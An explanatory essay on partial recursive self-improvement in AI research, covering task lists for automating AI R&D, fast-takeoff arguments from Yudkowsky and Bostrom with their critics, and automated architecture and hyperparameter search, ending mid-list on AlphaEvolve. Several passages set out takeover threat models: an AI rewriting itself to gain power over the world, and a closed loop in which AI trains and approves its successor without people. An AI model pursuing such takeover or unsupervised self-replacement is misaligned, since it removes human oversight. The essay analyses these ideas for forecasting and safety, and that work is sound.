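# Partial recursive self-improvement: which parts of AI research could be automated by 2030, and why that may not mean a fast takeoff

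## What work goes into building an AI model, and what would it mean for AI to take it over?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems improve AI systems, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It is called partial if people still do some of the work, and full if they do none. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom later argued that this process could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, which is now called a fast takeoff, or "foom".

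Partial recursive self-improvement is already ordinary practice at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their day. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of researchers from those companies, forecasters and policy experts. It found that the companies use their own best models to build better ones, and that each new generation takes over tasks that people used to do. The participants disagreed about where this leads. Some expected rapid progress towards very high degrees of automation, while others expected a plateau much earlier. Much of that disagreement is about how AI research works.

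### From a design to a released model

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed scheme for combining them with an input text to produce an output. This scheme is the network's architecture. It determines how many layers of calculation there are and how information passes between them. Today's frontier models all use one family of architectures, the Transformer, but designers still have many choices to make within it. They also choose hyperparameters, which are training settings that the network does not learn from data, such as how large a correction to make to the weights after each batch of text. Nobody can work out the best choices on paper, so labs train many small models, compare them, and use the promising settings in larger ones.

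Other staff meanwhile collect the training data, mostly text and code, and remove duplicates, junk and material they do not want the model to learn. Toner and colleagues report that companies also use language models at massive scale to filter training data and to grade solutions to problems. This technique, called "LLM-as-a-judge", has a language model make assessments that would once have needed a person.

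Pretraining comes next and is the largest single training run. A training run takes a model from its starting weights to its finished ones, and for a frontier model it can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The network reads a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment, and the training software then adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. The average error of these predictions is called the pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes this loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such forecasts let a lab use cheap runs to learn something about an expensive one.

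A freshly pretrained model continues text. Post-training turns it into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For a programming task, the score can come from running the code against tests. Where no mechanical check exists, as with tactful advice, it can come from a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's outputs. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. It needs many practice tasks, each with its own scoring, which researchers call environments. One company employee at the July 2025 workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of them, far more than he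 could have made himself.

Before release, the lab evaluates the model on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and checks it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. If the results are poor, the team may return to post-training or an earlier stage. If the model passes, engineers put it on servers that answer users' requests, and keeping that service fast and stable takes ongoing work. The lab's own researchers have often been using the model for weeks before release.

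All of this work draws on two kinds of skill. Toner and colleagues separate the tasks of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results and dividing up the lab's computing power, from those of research engineers, such as writing the code for an experiment, fixing bugs and assembling datasets. The division is rough, since many people do both, but it matters because AI came into wide use for engineering tasks first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, makes nearly the same distinction. The company writes that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue.

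### A task list for AI research

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the United States, but it is too coarse for AI research. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything an AI engineer does in a day. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a finer list of more than sixty tasks, made only for frontier AI companies. The group compiled the list from a literature review and its own brainstorming. For an earlier report, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Epoch AI asked eight researchers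 and engineers about their daily work and how much of it AI might take over.

The list follows the research cycle in six phases, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the project, gives as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. A small project passes through all six. Suppose someone suspects that a reward model favours long answers over good ones. A team has to decide that this is worth its time, design a comparison that would reveal the bias, build the data and code, run the training, analyze whether the answers improved or only got shorter, and communicate the result to whoever is responsible for the next model. Each phase divides further. "Run", for instance, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large computing clusters and keeping the service reliable for users.

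Epoch AI split a task wherever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It divided tasks more finely if they call for research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust, because people disagree most about those tasks. It considered sorting tasks by stage of model development instead, but rejected this partly because work such as writing experiment code would appear under every stage.

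Each task has an automation level from 0 to 5. In the table below, the middle column summarizes Epoch AI's definitions, and the right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical case in which an engineer has to find out why a training run crashed.

| Level | What AI does | The crashed training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The engineer reads the logs alone |
| 1 | Occasional convenience; the work itself does not change | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
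| 2 | Speeds up parts; the human mostly drives and reviews everything | AI condenses the logs and suggests causes; the engineer checks each one and writes the fix |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | The engineer names a suspect; AI writes and runs the test; the engineer picks the next step |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | The engineer asks for the cause; AI finds it and drafts a repair; the engineer approves it |
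| 5 | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run |

Something close to level 4 has happened at Anthropic. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Anthropic reports that Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. The company chose this one incident to illustrate what its model can do. A rating for the task as a whole would have to reflect how often such requests succeed.

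A task list is useful alongside benchmarks because a benchmark score can climb steeply without reflecting most of the job. Epoch AI's example is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tests behind that number include jobs like fine-tuning a small language model, but not coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Forecasters who extend the trend line are therefore relying on the tasks that are easy to measure. With a task list, they can also see which tasks a higher score bears on and follow the share of tasks at each level from year to year. Companies have begun to publish figures on the same question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, includes a measure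 of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI.

The list has several acknowledged weaknesses. The ratings are subjective. Nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply, so the number of automated tasks can't be used to predict how fast progress will be. Some tasks may become unnecessary. For example, AI systems might not need to write summary memos if they have other ways of passing on findings. A more serious problem, noted in a footnote, is that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. In that case, a list based on today's workflow would "completely miss the action", and low ratings would be little reason for reassurance.

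### Tool, partial loop, closed loop

People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in a wide and a narrow sense, which causes a good deal of confusion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. This includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build new ones from scratch. Anthropic keeps the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". In Ord's sense, RSI has been under way for years. Calling the two ends of the range partial and full RSI avoids the confusion.

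AI can be a mere tool in the process, like a spreadsheet that makes a researcher faster but is not improved by the research. Some observers at the 2025 workshop saw it that way, comparing AI assistance to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Early on, Anthropic staff used chatbots in much this way, asking for short snippets of code and pasting them into their own files.

A partial loop exists when each new AI model can write more of its successor's code than the previous model could, while people still choose the direction and judge the results. There is no sharp boundary between this and using AI as a tool. One rough test is to estimate how much the next model would be delayed if the lab lost its newest one. A delay of a few days means AI is a tool, while a delay of many months means the loop is contributing substantially to progress.

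In a closed loop, AI does every step without waiting for a person. It picks the research questions, runs the experiments, trains its successor, decides whether the successor is good enough, and hands the work over to it. Anthropic's timeline dates this stage "20XX?".

None of these cases determines how fast AI improves. Ord's definition explicitly includes loops that only multiply the speed of progress by a fixed amount and loops whose gains soon fade. A closed loop could be slow if every generation needed a training run of several months, while a partial loop could be fast if the human steps were few and brief. Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but it doesn't specify how quickly that would happen.

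### Putting numbers on the speed

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a lab trains its next model with three times the computing power, and better methods get the same result from half the computation, effective compute rises sixfold. Once AI does research, efficiency also affects how much AI labour is available. Ord writes the total amount of this labour as *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the compute devoted to the research and *A* is the AI's computational efficiency. Doubling the efficiency doubles the AI workforce on the same chips. This is the simplest mathematical form of the feedback, and Ord points out that it describes more labour rather than greater intelligence.

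Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, rather than to train or serve the final model. Labour uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities as a whole improve, relative to an earlier period. A large labour uplift may not produce an equally large gain in pace, and an example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ.

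Suppose the lab above achieves its sixfold gain every year, threefold from more compute and twofold from better methods. Its researchers find better methods in ten-day cycles, with four days of their own work followed by six days of waiting while experiments run. AI now gives them a labour uplift of 4, which cuts the four days of work to one. The experiments still take six days because the compute available for them is unchanged. A cycle therefore takes seven days, and the lab completes 10/7, or about 1.43, times as many a year. If each cycle contributes as much as before, better methods now yield a factor of 2^1.43 ≈ 2.7 a year instead of 2. Compute still grows threefold, so effective compute grows by 3 × 2.7, or roughly eightfold, instead of sixfold. That is about 3.0 doublings a year instead of 2.6, so a fourfold labour uplift has raised the pace of progress by about 17%.

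Real researchers would adapt, for instance by using the spare time to choose better experiments, which would increase the gain. Labour uplift is also hard to measure. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, considered Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so this does not mean that they were doing eight times as much research. Kwa still put the uplift above 2, using standard economic assumptions and supposing that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR dispute this conclusion.

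Estimates of what it would take to double the pace of progress differ even more. Anthropic has said that labour uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it observes. In a reply titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research interprets this as an uplift of about 40x and guesses that about 5x would be enough.

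## What did Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue, and what did their critics answer?

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He set out much of it in a 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In the summary by Häggström (2013), a Swedish mathematician, Hanson expected people to copy human minds into software, which would quickly transform the labour market and the economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to recursive self-improvement, which he thought could, within perhaps weeks or even hours, produce an AI able to take over the world.

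### A designer that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky observes that the processes that produce complex designs have so far barely changed how they themselves work. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but cats do not improve natural selection. Sexual reproduction is a rare exception, because it evolved and then changed how evolution works. People invented science, and each discovery led to others, but people made these discoveries with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Yudkowsky calls this nearly unchanged layer the protected meta level. An AI that fully understood its own code would have no such layer, because it could use any gain in design skill to redesign itself.

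Yudkowsky explained the consequence with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the distance it covers grows linearly. If its speed is proportional to the distance x it has covered, so that dx/dt = ax, the distance grows exponentially. He calls this folding a curve in on itself, and folding a curve that is already exponential makes it steeper still. Suppose that computer chips double in speed every 18 months under human engineers, and that programs running on the newest chips then take over the engineering. They need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next and 4.5 for the one after. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so computing speed would become infinite after three years.

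Yudkowsky does not believe that figure, and he expects better software to matter more than faster chips. He uses the exercise only to argue that if constant effort produces steady progress on a problem, effort that grows with the progress should make it accelerate. He infers that a self-improving system without outside help will either stall, because it is too weak to make significant improvements, or take off. Some systems might make slow, steady progress in between, but he thinks that range is narrow and that any system in it would be moving towards takeoff.

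This prediction applies only to AI that improves itself "without outside help." People and AI working together can keep up steady progress for years, so the partial loops at today's AI companies do not refute it.

### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the argument as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Cognitive reinvestment means using the products of thought to create larger, faster or better-designed minds, and the returns are how much additional thinking each round makes possible. Good had treated the explosion as certain, but Yudkowsky regards it as depending on the size of these returns, which nobody has measured.

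Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. In Fermi's pile *k* reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

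Output doubled slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, those released at once, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction depended on the delayed neutrons and could grow only as fast as they appeared. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. That tiny increase in *k* would have made growth more than a thousand times as fast, because the reaction would no longer have depended on the delayed neutrons.

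Yudkowsky uses *k* to sort positions on AI. With *k* below 1, self-improvement fizzles, perhaps because each equal gain in ability takes exponentially more computation. With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth as science and trade already do, and people have some chance to react. His own position corresponds to a prompt *k* far above 1. For that to be right, an AI must get large gains from doing better computer science than its inventors, using chips it already has or can quickly rent. It must keep reinvesting those gains until it has a huge advantage over people, then turn that advantage into practical power, for instance by designing molecular machines. He does not commit to a duration, and writes that the period before superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds".

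The delayed neutrons are also a good analogy for a partial loop. An AI company's *k* could be above 1 when counting the combined work of its staff and models, but below 1 when counting only what the models achieve unaided. Improvement would then compound, but no faster than people and long experiments allowed.

### Evidence from fossils, chess and science

Much of the case for high returns comes from human evolution. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, each step in the human line should have taken natural selection much longer than the one before. By Yudkowsky's rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, but the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only 1.8 million. Human brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though they now use a fifth of the body's energy. If better-organized brains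 had run into sharply diminishing returns, evolution could have shrunk them to save energy without reducing ability. Their growth suggests that better organization made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

One objection is that selection pressure on brains may have increased over time, in which case the later steps took less time only because the pressure was stronger. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened, but argues that returns still can't have fallen steeply. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* probability of spreading through a population of *N*, and spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. If each new improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage, most would have vanished and evolution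 would have stalled. He concedes that the objection could still hold if small gains in cleverness won outsized rewards in the competition for mates.

Another objection is that humans reached the Moon partly because language lets billions of them share and accumulate knowledge, which chimpanzees can barely do. A species crosses that threshold only once, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees may be a poor guide to what still better brains would achieve. Yudkowsky agrees that such thresholds exist but doubts that humans have crossed them all, since people cannot copy their skills into one another or rewrite their own thinking. His doubt is reasonable, but it is not evidence that further thresholds are close.

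The fossil record is evidence against the view that every modest gain in intelligence needs vastly more hardware. It is less direct evidence of how hard the work will be for engineers. Yudkowsky argues that foresight should make every stage easier for them than it was for natural selection, but he admits that the relative difficulty of the stages could still differ.

The history of technology is more mixed. For a fixed chess program, exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Better programs brought much larger gains. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. However, human programmers had supplied the ideas for the better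 program.

Science as a whole fits Yudkowsky's argument poorly. The number of papers published each year doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that human institutions are mostly to blame, because researchers train for years, communicate slowly and work within bureaucracies, while an AI could copy a skill in moments. Another possible explanation is that discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. AIs doing research would face that difficulty too, so how fast self-improvement could go depends heavily on which explanation is right.

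### Hanson and the thousands of small insights

Hanson opened the exchange collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky by imagining a company called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve its other tools, keeps the best versions to itself, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a team to do it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Few groups have had such a head start on such an important technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its members do not seem to have become radically more productive, even at improving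 their own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

If AI progress works this way, one project will struggle to get ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself, because most of what it needs comes from outside. Competitors also learn from one another. Hanson listed leaked information and shared standards among the factors that keep a leader's advantage small, and thought both had made farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs. He still expected growth to be fast. Based on earlier jumps in growth, such as those that followed farming and industry, he thought the next one could cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

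Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change how their users' minds worked. He thought the deciding factor was how quickly a competitor could turn its output into resources for producing more, and that an AI that rewrites itself would do this much faster than a team with better software. He also thought that people combine their efforts badly, citing a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand participants. He later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the evidence considerably.

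Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that economists had already tested on other cases. Yudkowsky answered with an idea from the economist Robert Lucas, that a pattern observed under one set of conditions may break when the conditions change. A growth curve produced by human researchers therefore need not hold once the researchers are smarter than humans. This is a good reason to expect growth to depart from the old curve, but it does not show by how much. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made "only vague qualitative predictions".

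Yudkowsky moved some way towards Hanson on whether there would be one winner or many. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, and by 2013 this had helped persuade him that a takeoff spread across many AIs was not completely unthinkable. He still leaned towards a single leader, because even a few days' lead could become decisive if returns were high enough.

Yudkowsky has kept the core of his argument, though he later acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had advanced faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson implied. He still firmly predicted that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as his example of extreme human ability, would take off. He has always been less sure how far below that level takeoff could start.

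### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question into a short formula in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves equals optimization power *O* divided by recalcitrance *R*:

dI/dt = O / R

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Programmers and scientists supply it at first, and the system can contribute more as it develops. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Timing and takeoff (75-80)*, a set of reading notes on the book, defines it as the inverse of responsiveness, so a given amount of effort brings little progress when recalcitrance is high.

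Bostrom expects optimization power to rise because people will put more work into a promising project and the system will contribute more to its own improvement. He uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system becomes the main source of that improvement. After the crossover, a better system makes larger improvements to itself, which make it better again. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, he also thinks recalcitrance is likely to fall, and concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one.

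According to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Many people now use "fast takeoff" for anything up to a few months, which includes the quicker part of Bostrom's moderate class.

The formula is informative only with an assumption about recalcitrance. Suppose the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, so that *O* = *cI*. Suppose also that its intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year. The table shows how many months each doubling then takes.

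| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance… | Equation | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halves | dI/dt = I² | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| stays the same | dI/dt = I | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| doubles | dI/dt = 1 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| quadruples | dI/dt = 1/I | 18 | 72 | 288 |

If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential but not necessarily fast, since the doubling time could be eight months or ten years. If recalcitrance halves with every doubling of intelligence, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), with *t* in years, and intelligence becomes infinite after one year. Physical limits would intervene before then, but the system would approach them very suddenly. If recalcitrance doubles each time, the system's growing ability and the growing difficulty cancel out, and progress is linear. If it quadruples, the third doubling takes 24 years, even though the system is working on itself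 full time with increasing skill.

Self-improvement therefore does not guarantee an explosion, and the dispute is mainly about recalcitrance. Part of Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance is that spare computing power, or a large stock of written knowledge, may already be available to software able to exploit it. However, a system can use up such a reserve only once, and AI developers may have used much of it before any crossover. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that costs in the computer industry fell while production was expanding exponentially, so the progress may reflect growing effort rather than improvements getting easier as they accumulate. In many fields, returns diminish as effort accumulates.

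Bostrom also did not supply a unit of intelligence. If researchers measured intelligence by the logarithm of *I*, the exponential row in the table would become a straight line, even though the AI itself had not changed. The row that reaches infinity after one year would still do so on the new scale. Later models avoid some of this trouble by replacing recalcitrance with returns to research (*r*), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can at least try to estimate *r* from data.

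### Christiano on the systems that come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build very powerful AI before anyone built incredibly powerful AI. The weaker AI would already transform the economy, perhaps raising annual growth in world output to 50% some years before other systems raised it to 100%. A later system would then face many capable competitors and have less room to pull ahead. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that his main disagreement with supporters of a fast takeoff is over whether weaker systems will already have radically changed the world before incredibly powerful AI arrives, as he expects.

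He also proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this test would be faster than any economic growth on record.

Yudkowsky's side could answer with the example of the nuclear pile. Fermi's team laid 56 layers of bricks before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, and those layers did not produce a slightly weaker one. Steady improvement in the ingredients can therefore lead to an abrupt change in the result. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible for AI too, since adding enough computing power to a design might push its *k* from below 1 to above it. Weaker systems would then come first, as Christiano assumes, but they would not have the effects he expects.

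*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a simple model to show that the economic test can class smooth and quite similar growth in AI output as either a fast or a slow takeoff. Suppose human output stays constant and AI output, which can replace it, triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, and over those four years the economy grew by a factor of 1.98. This is just short of doubling, so the test classes the takeoff as fast. If AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 a year instead, the economy grows by a factor of 2.9 in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the test classes the takeoff as slow.

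Later work following Christiano's approach still predicts a short transition. In a framework published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. That would be far slower than Yudkowsky's hours or weeks, but it would still give governments very little time to prepare.

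Developments inside AI companies so far fit Christiano's picture better, because weaker systems came first and already do useful research work. They don't settle whether some later improvement will make AI progress self-sustaining, as the 57th layer did for the reaction in Fermi's pile.

### Chollet on the environment

François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to his own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, intelligence is always tied to a situation. A brain works as part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and most human intelligence resides in our civilization. Chollet argued that the environment is the current bottleneck, so improving the brain alone would achieve little.

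Chollet backed this with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including prediction in worlds where the future is unrelated to the past. Our world has regularities, and a method that exploits them can beat chance on the problems people care about. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger on this point.

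On the role of the environment, Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees. Humans are much smarter and have far more power to reshape the world, which suggests that brains matter a great deal. Chollet can answer that a human who grew up without any culture would not reshape much. An AI, though, would start out with access to recorded human knowledge.

Chollet also makes an objection that does not depend on denying general intelligence. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it typically does not lead to an explosion because "no system exists in isolation". When one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

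Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this in 2013. He wrote that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be twice as frustrated about telescope time, and that slow instruments might hold back a takeoff as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. But many laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers, not equipment, are the limit in most fields. He compared a fast AI to a civilization shut in a box with a slow internet connection, which it would first use to get better ways of acting on the world. The benefit of thinking faster depends on the field. Mathematics needs almost no equipment, whereas AI research needs experiments on expensive chips, which AI companies already run overnight.

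### When people still do part of the work

Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving AI has no protected level, meaning that it can improve every part of the process that improves it. This holds only under full automation, because in a partial loop some of the process stays outside the AI's reach. In 2008 he discussed a comparable case, a series of drugs that each add five IQ points and touch the protected level only slightly. He could believe that the world economy would then double in about seven years instead of the roughly fifteen it took at the time, which would be a large change but not an explosion. AI assistants also strengthen human researchers without replacing them, but unlike the drugs, each generation of assistants helps to build a stronger one.

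The claim that self-improvement must either stall or take off also assumes an AI that works alone, as does the idea that an AI could rewrite itself within hours. One project can leave the rest of the world behind only if its own AI supplies most of its improvements, and partial self-improvement does not guarantee that.

Recalcitrance, by contrast, matters whoever does the research. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a mixed team of people and AI faces the same increasing difficulty as an AI working alone. The evidence from evolution, chess and science is therefore also relevant to partial self-improvement, as are the objections of Hanson, Christiano and Chollet. Hanson's objection is stronger under partial automation than under full automation, because an AI that still depends on people cannot generate all the small insights by itself.

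Bostrom's crossover lies between the two cases. Suppose recalcitrance is constant, people supply nine units of research effort and AI supplies one. When AI's contribution doubles, the total rises from 10 to 11, so progress speeds up by only 10%. At the crossover, AI also supplies nine units, and progress is 1.8 times as fast as at the start. After three more doublings, AI supplies 72 units and progress is 8.1 times as fast as at the start. The theory therefore predicts a long period of modest acceleration before a sharp rise, but a loop that never takes off would also produce modest acceleration.

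AI effort and human effort can be added together only if AI effort can replace human effort. If a person has to check every result before the next step begins, AI work beyond what people can check adds nothing to *O*, and the pace levels off even when AI does nearly all the work.

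## How well can AI search for better architectures, training settings and code?

In some parts of AI development, a computer can check the results, so people can set up a search and leave it running overnight. The search program repeatedly changes a file, measures a score and keeps the change if the score improves. The file might describe a network's layers, list its training settings or contain the whole training program. The score might be the model's prediction error after five minutes of training, or the time a calculation takes.

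Researchers have used automated search to tune neural networks for well over a decade. Early systems picked from options that people had listed in advance, while today's systems use language models, which can rewrite the code.

### Choosing from a menu

Neural architecture search automates the design of a network's layers. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one small neural network, the controller, to design others that classify images. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters, which are small pattern detectors that the layer slides across the image. Each choice had four options, giving 64 possible layers and about 69 billion possible six-layer networks, even without the optional links between layers. The software trained each design the controller proposed on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small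 images, and measured its accuracy on images held back from training. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the controller to favour choices that had led to higher accuracy.

The controller tried 12,800 designs, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images, against 3.74% for the best comparable human design. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the running time as two weeks, while an earlier survey, *AutoML* (2019), gives 28 days. Even two weeks amounts to about 11,000 GPU-days for an improvement of 0.09 percentage points.

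Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether such a search needs a controller. They drew designs at random from a menu and stopped the poor ones early. Their best design had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a faster successor to Zoph and Le's method. Another method, DARTS, still beat random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. If random choices from the menu do nearly as well as learned ones, much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote it. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

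Hyperparameter tuning has a similar history. Grid search, the simplest method, tries every combination, so ten values for each of five settings means 100,000 training runs. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict how untried settings would score, and runs the promising ones. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay on the piecemeal automation of AI research, notes that modern tuning methods often use a tenth as much compute as grid search. But when there are many settings to tune, standard Bayesian methods do only about as well as random search, according to *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016).

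Stopping poor runs early also saves compute. Successive halving gives every candidate a little training, drops the worst, and gives the survivors more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through an example with 81 candidates. Each gets one unit of training, the best 27 get three units, the best nine get nine, the best three get 27, and the winner gets 81. Every round uses 81 units, so the search uses 405 in total, whereas training all 81 candidates fully would use 6,561. The method can drop a slow starter before its advantage shows. Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating the search with different numbers of candidates, with longer early runs when there are fewer. Li and colleagues found it 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian methods on a range of problems.

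None of this helps when a training run is too expensive to repeat. Labs then have to rely on settings found on small models, which used to be unreliable. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows that in an ordinary network the best learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights, shifts about tenfold as the layers widen from 256 units to 8,192. In a simple network, the best rate depends on width because the output is a sum over all the units in a layer, and a training step pushes their contributions in the same direction. The output therefore moves in proportion to the width, so a step that suits 256 units moves it 32 times as far with 8,192.

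The remedy is to adjust each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to its width, so that a training step has about the same effect at any model size. Using this method, *Tensor Programs V* reports tuning a model with 40 million parameters (adjustable weights) and copying the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining. Some settings still do not carry over, including those that stop a model from memorizing its training data.

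### Letting a language model propose the change

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google's AI lab DeepMind, searches over program code instead of a menu. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop that works roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that tests and scores any proposed program.
2. The system takes some of the better programs so far and puts them into a prompt.
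3. Google's Gemini language models propose changes. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a stronger, slower one supplies better-considered suggestions.
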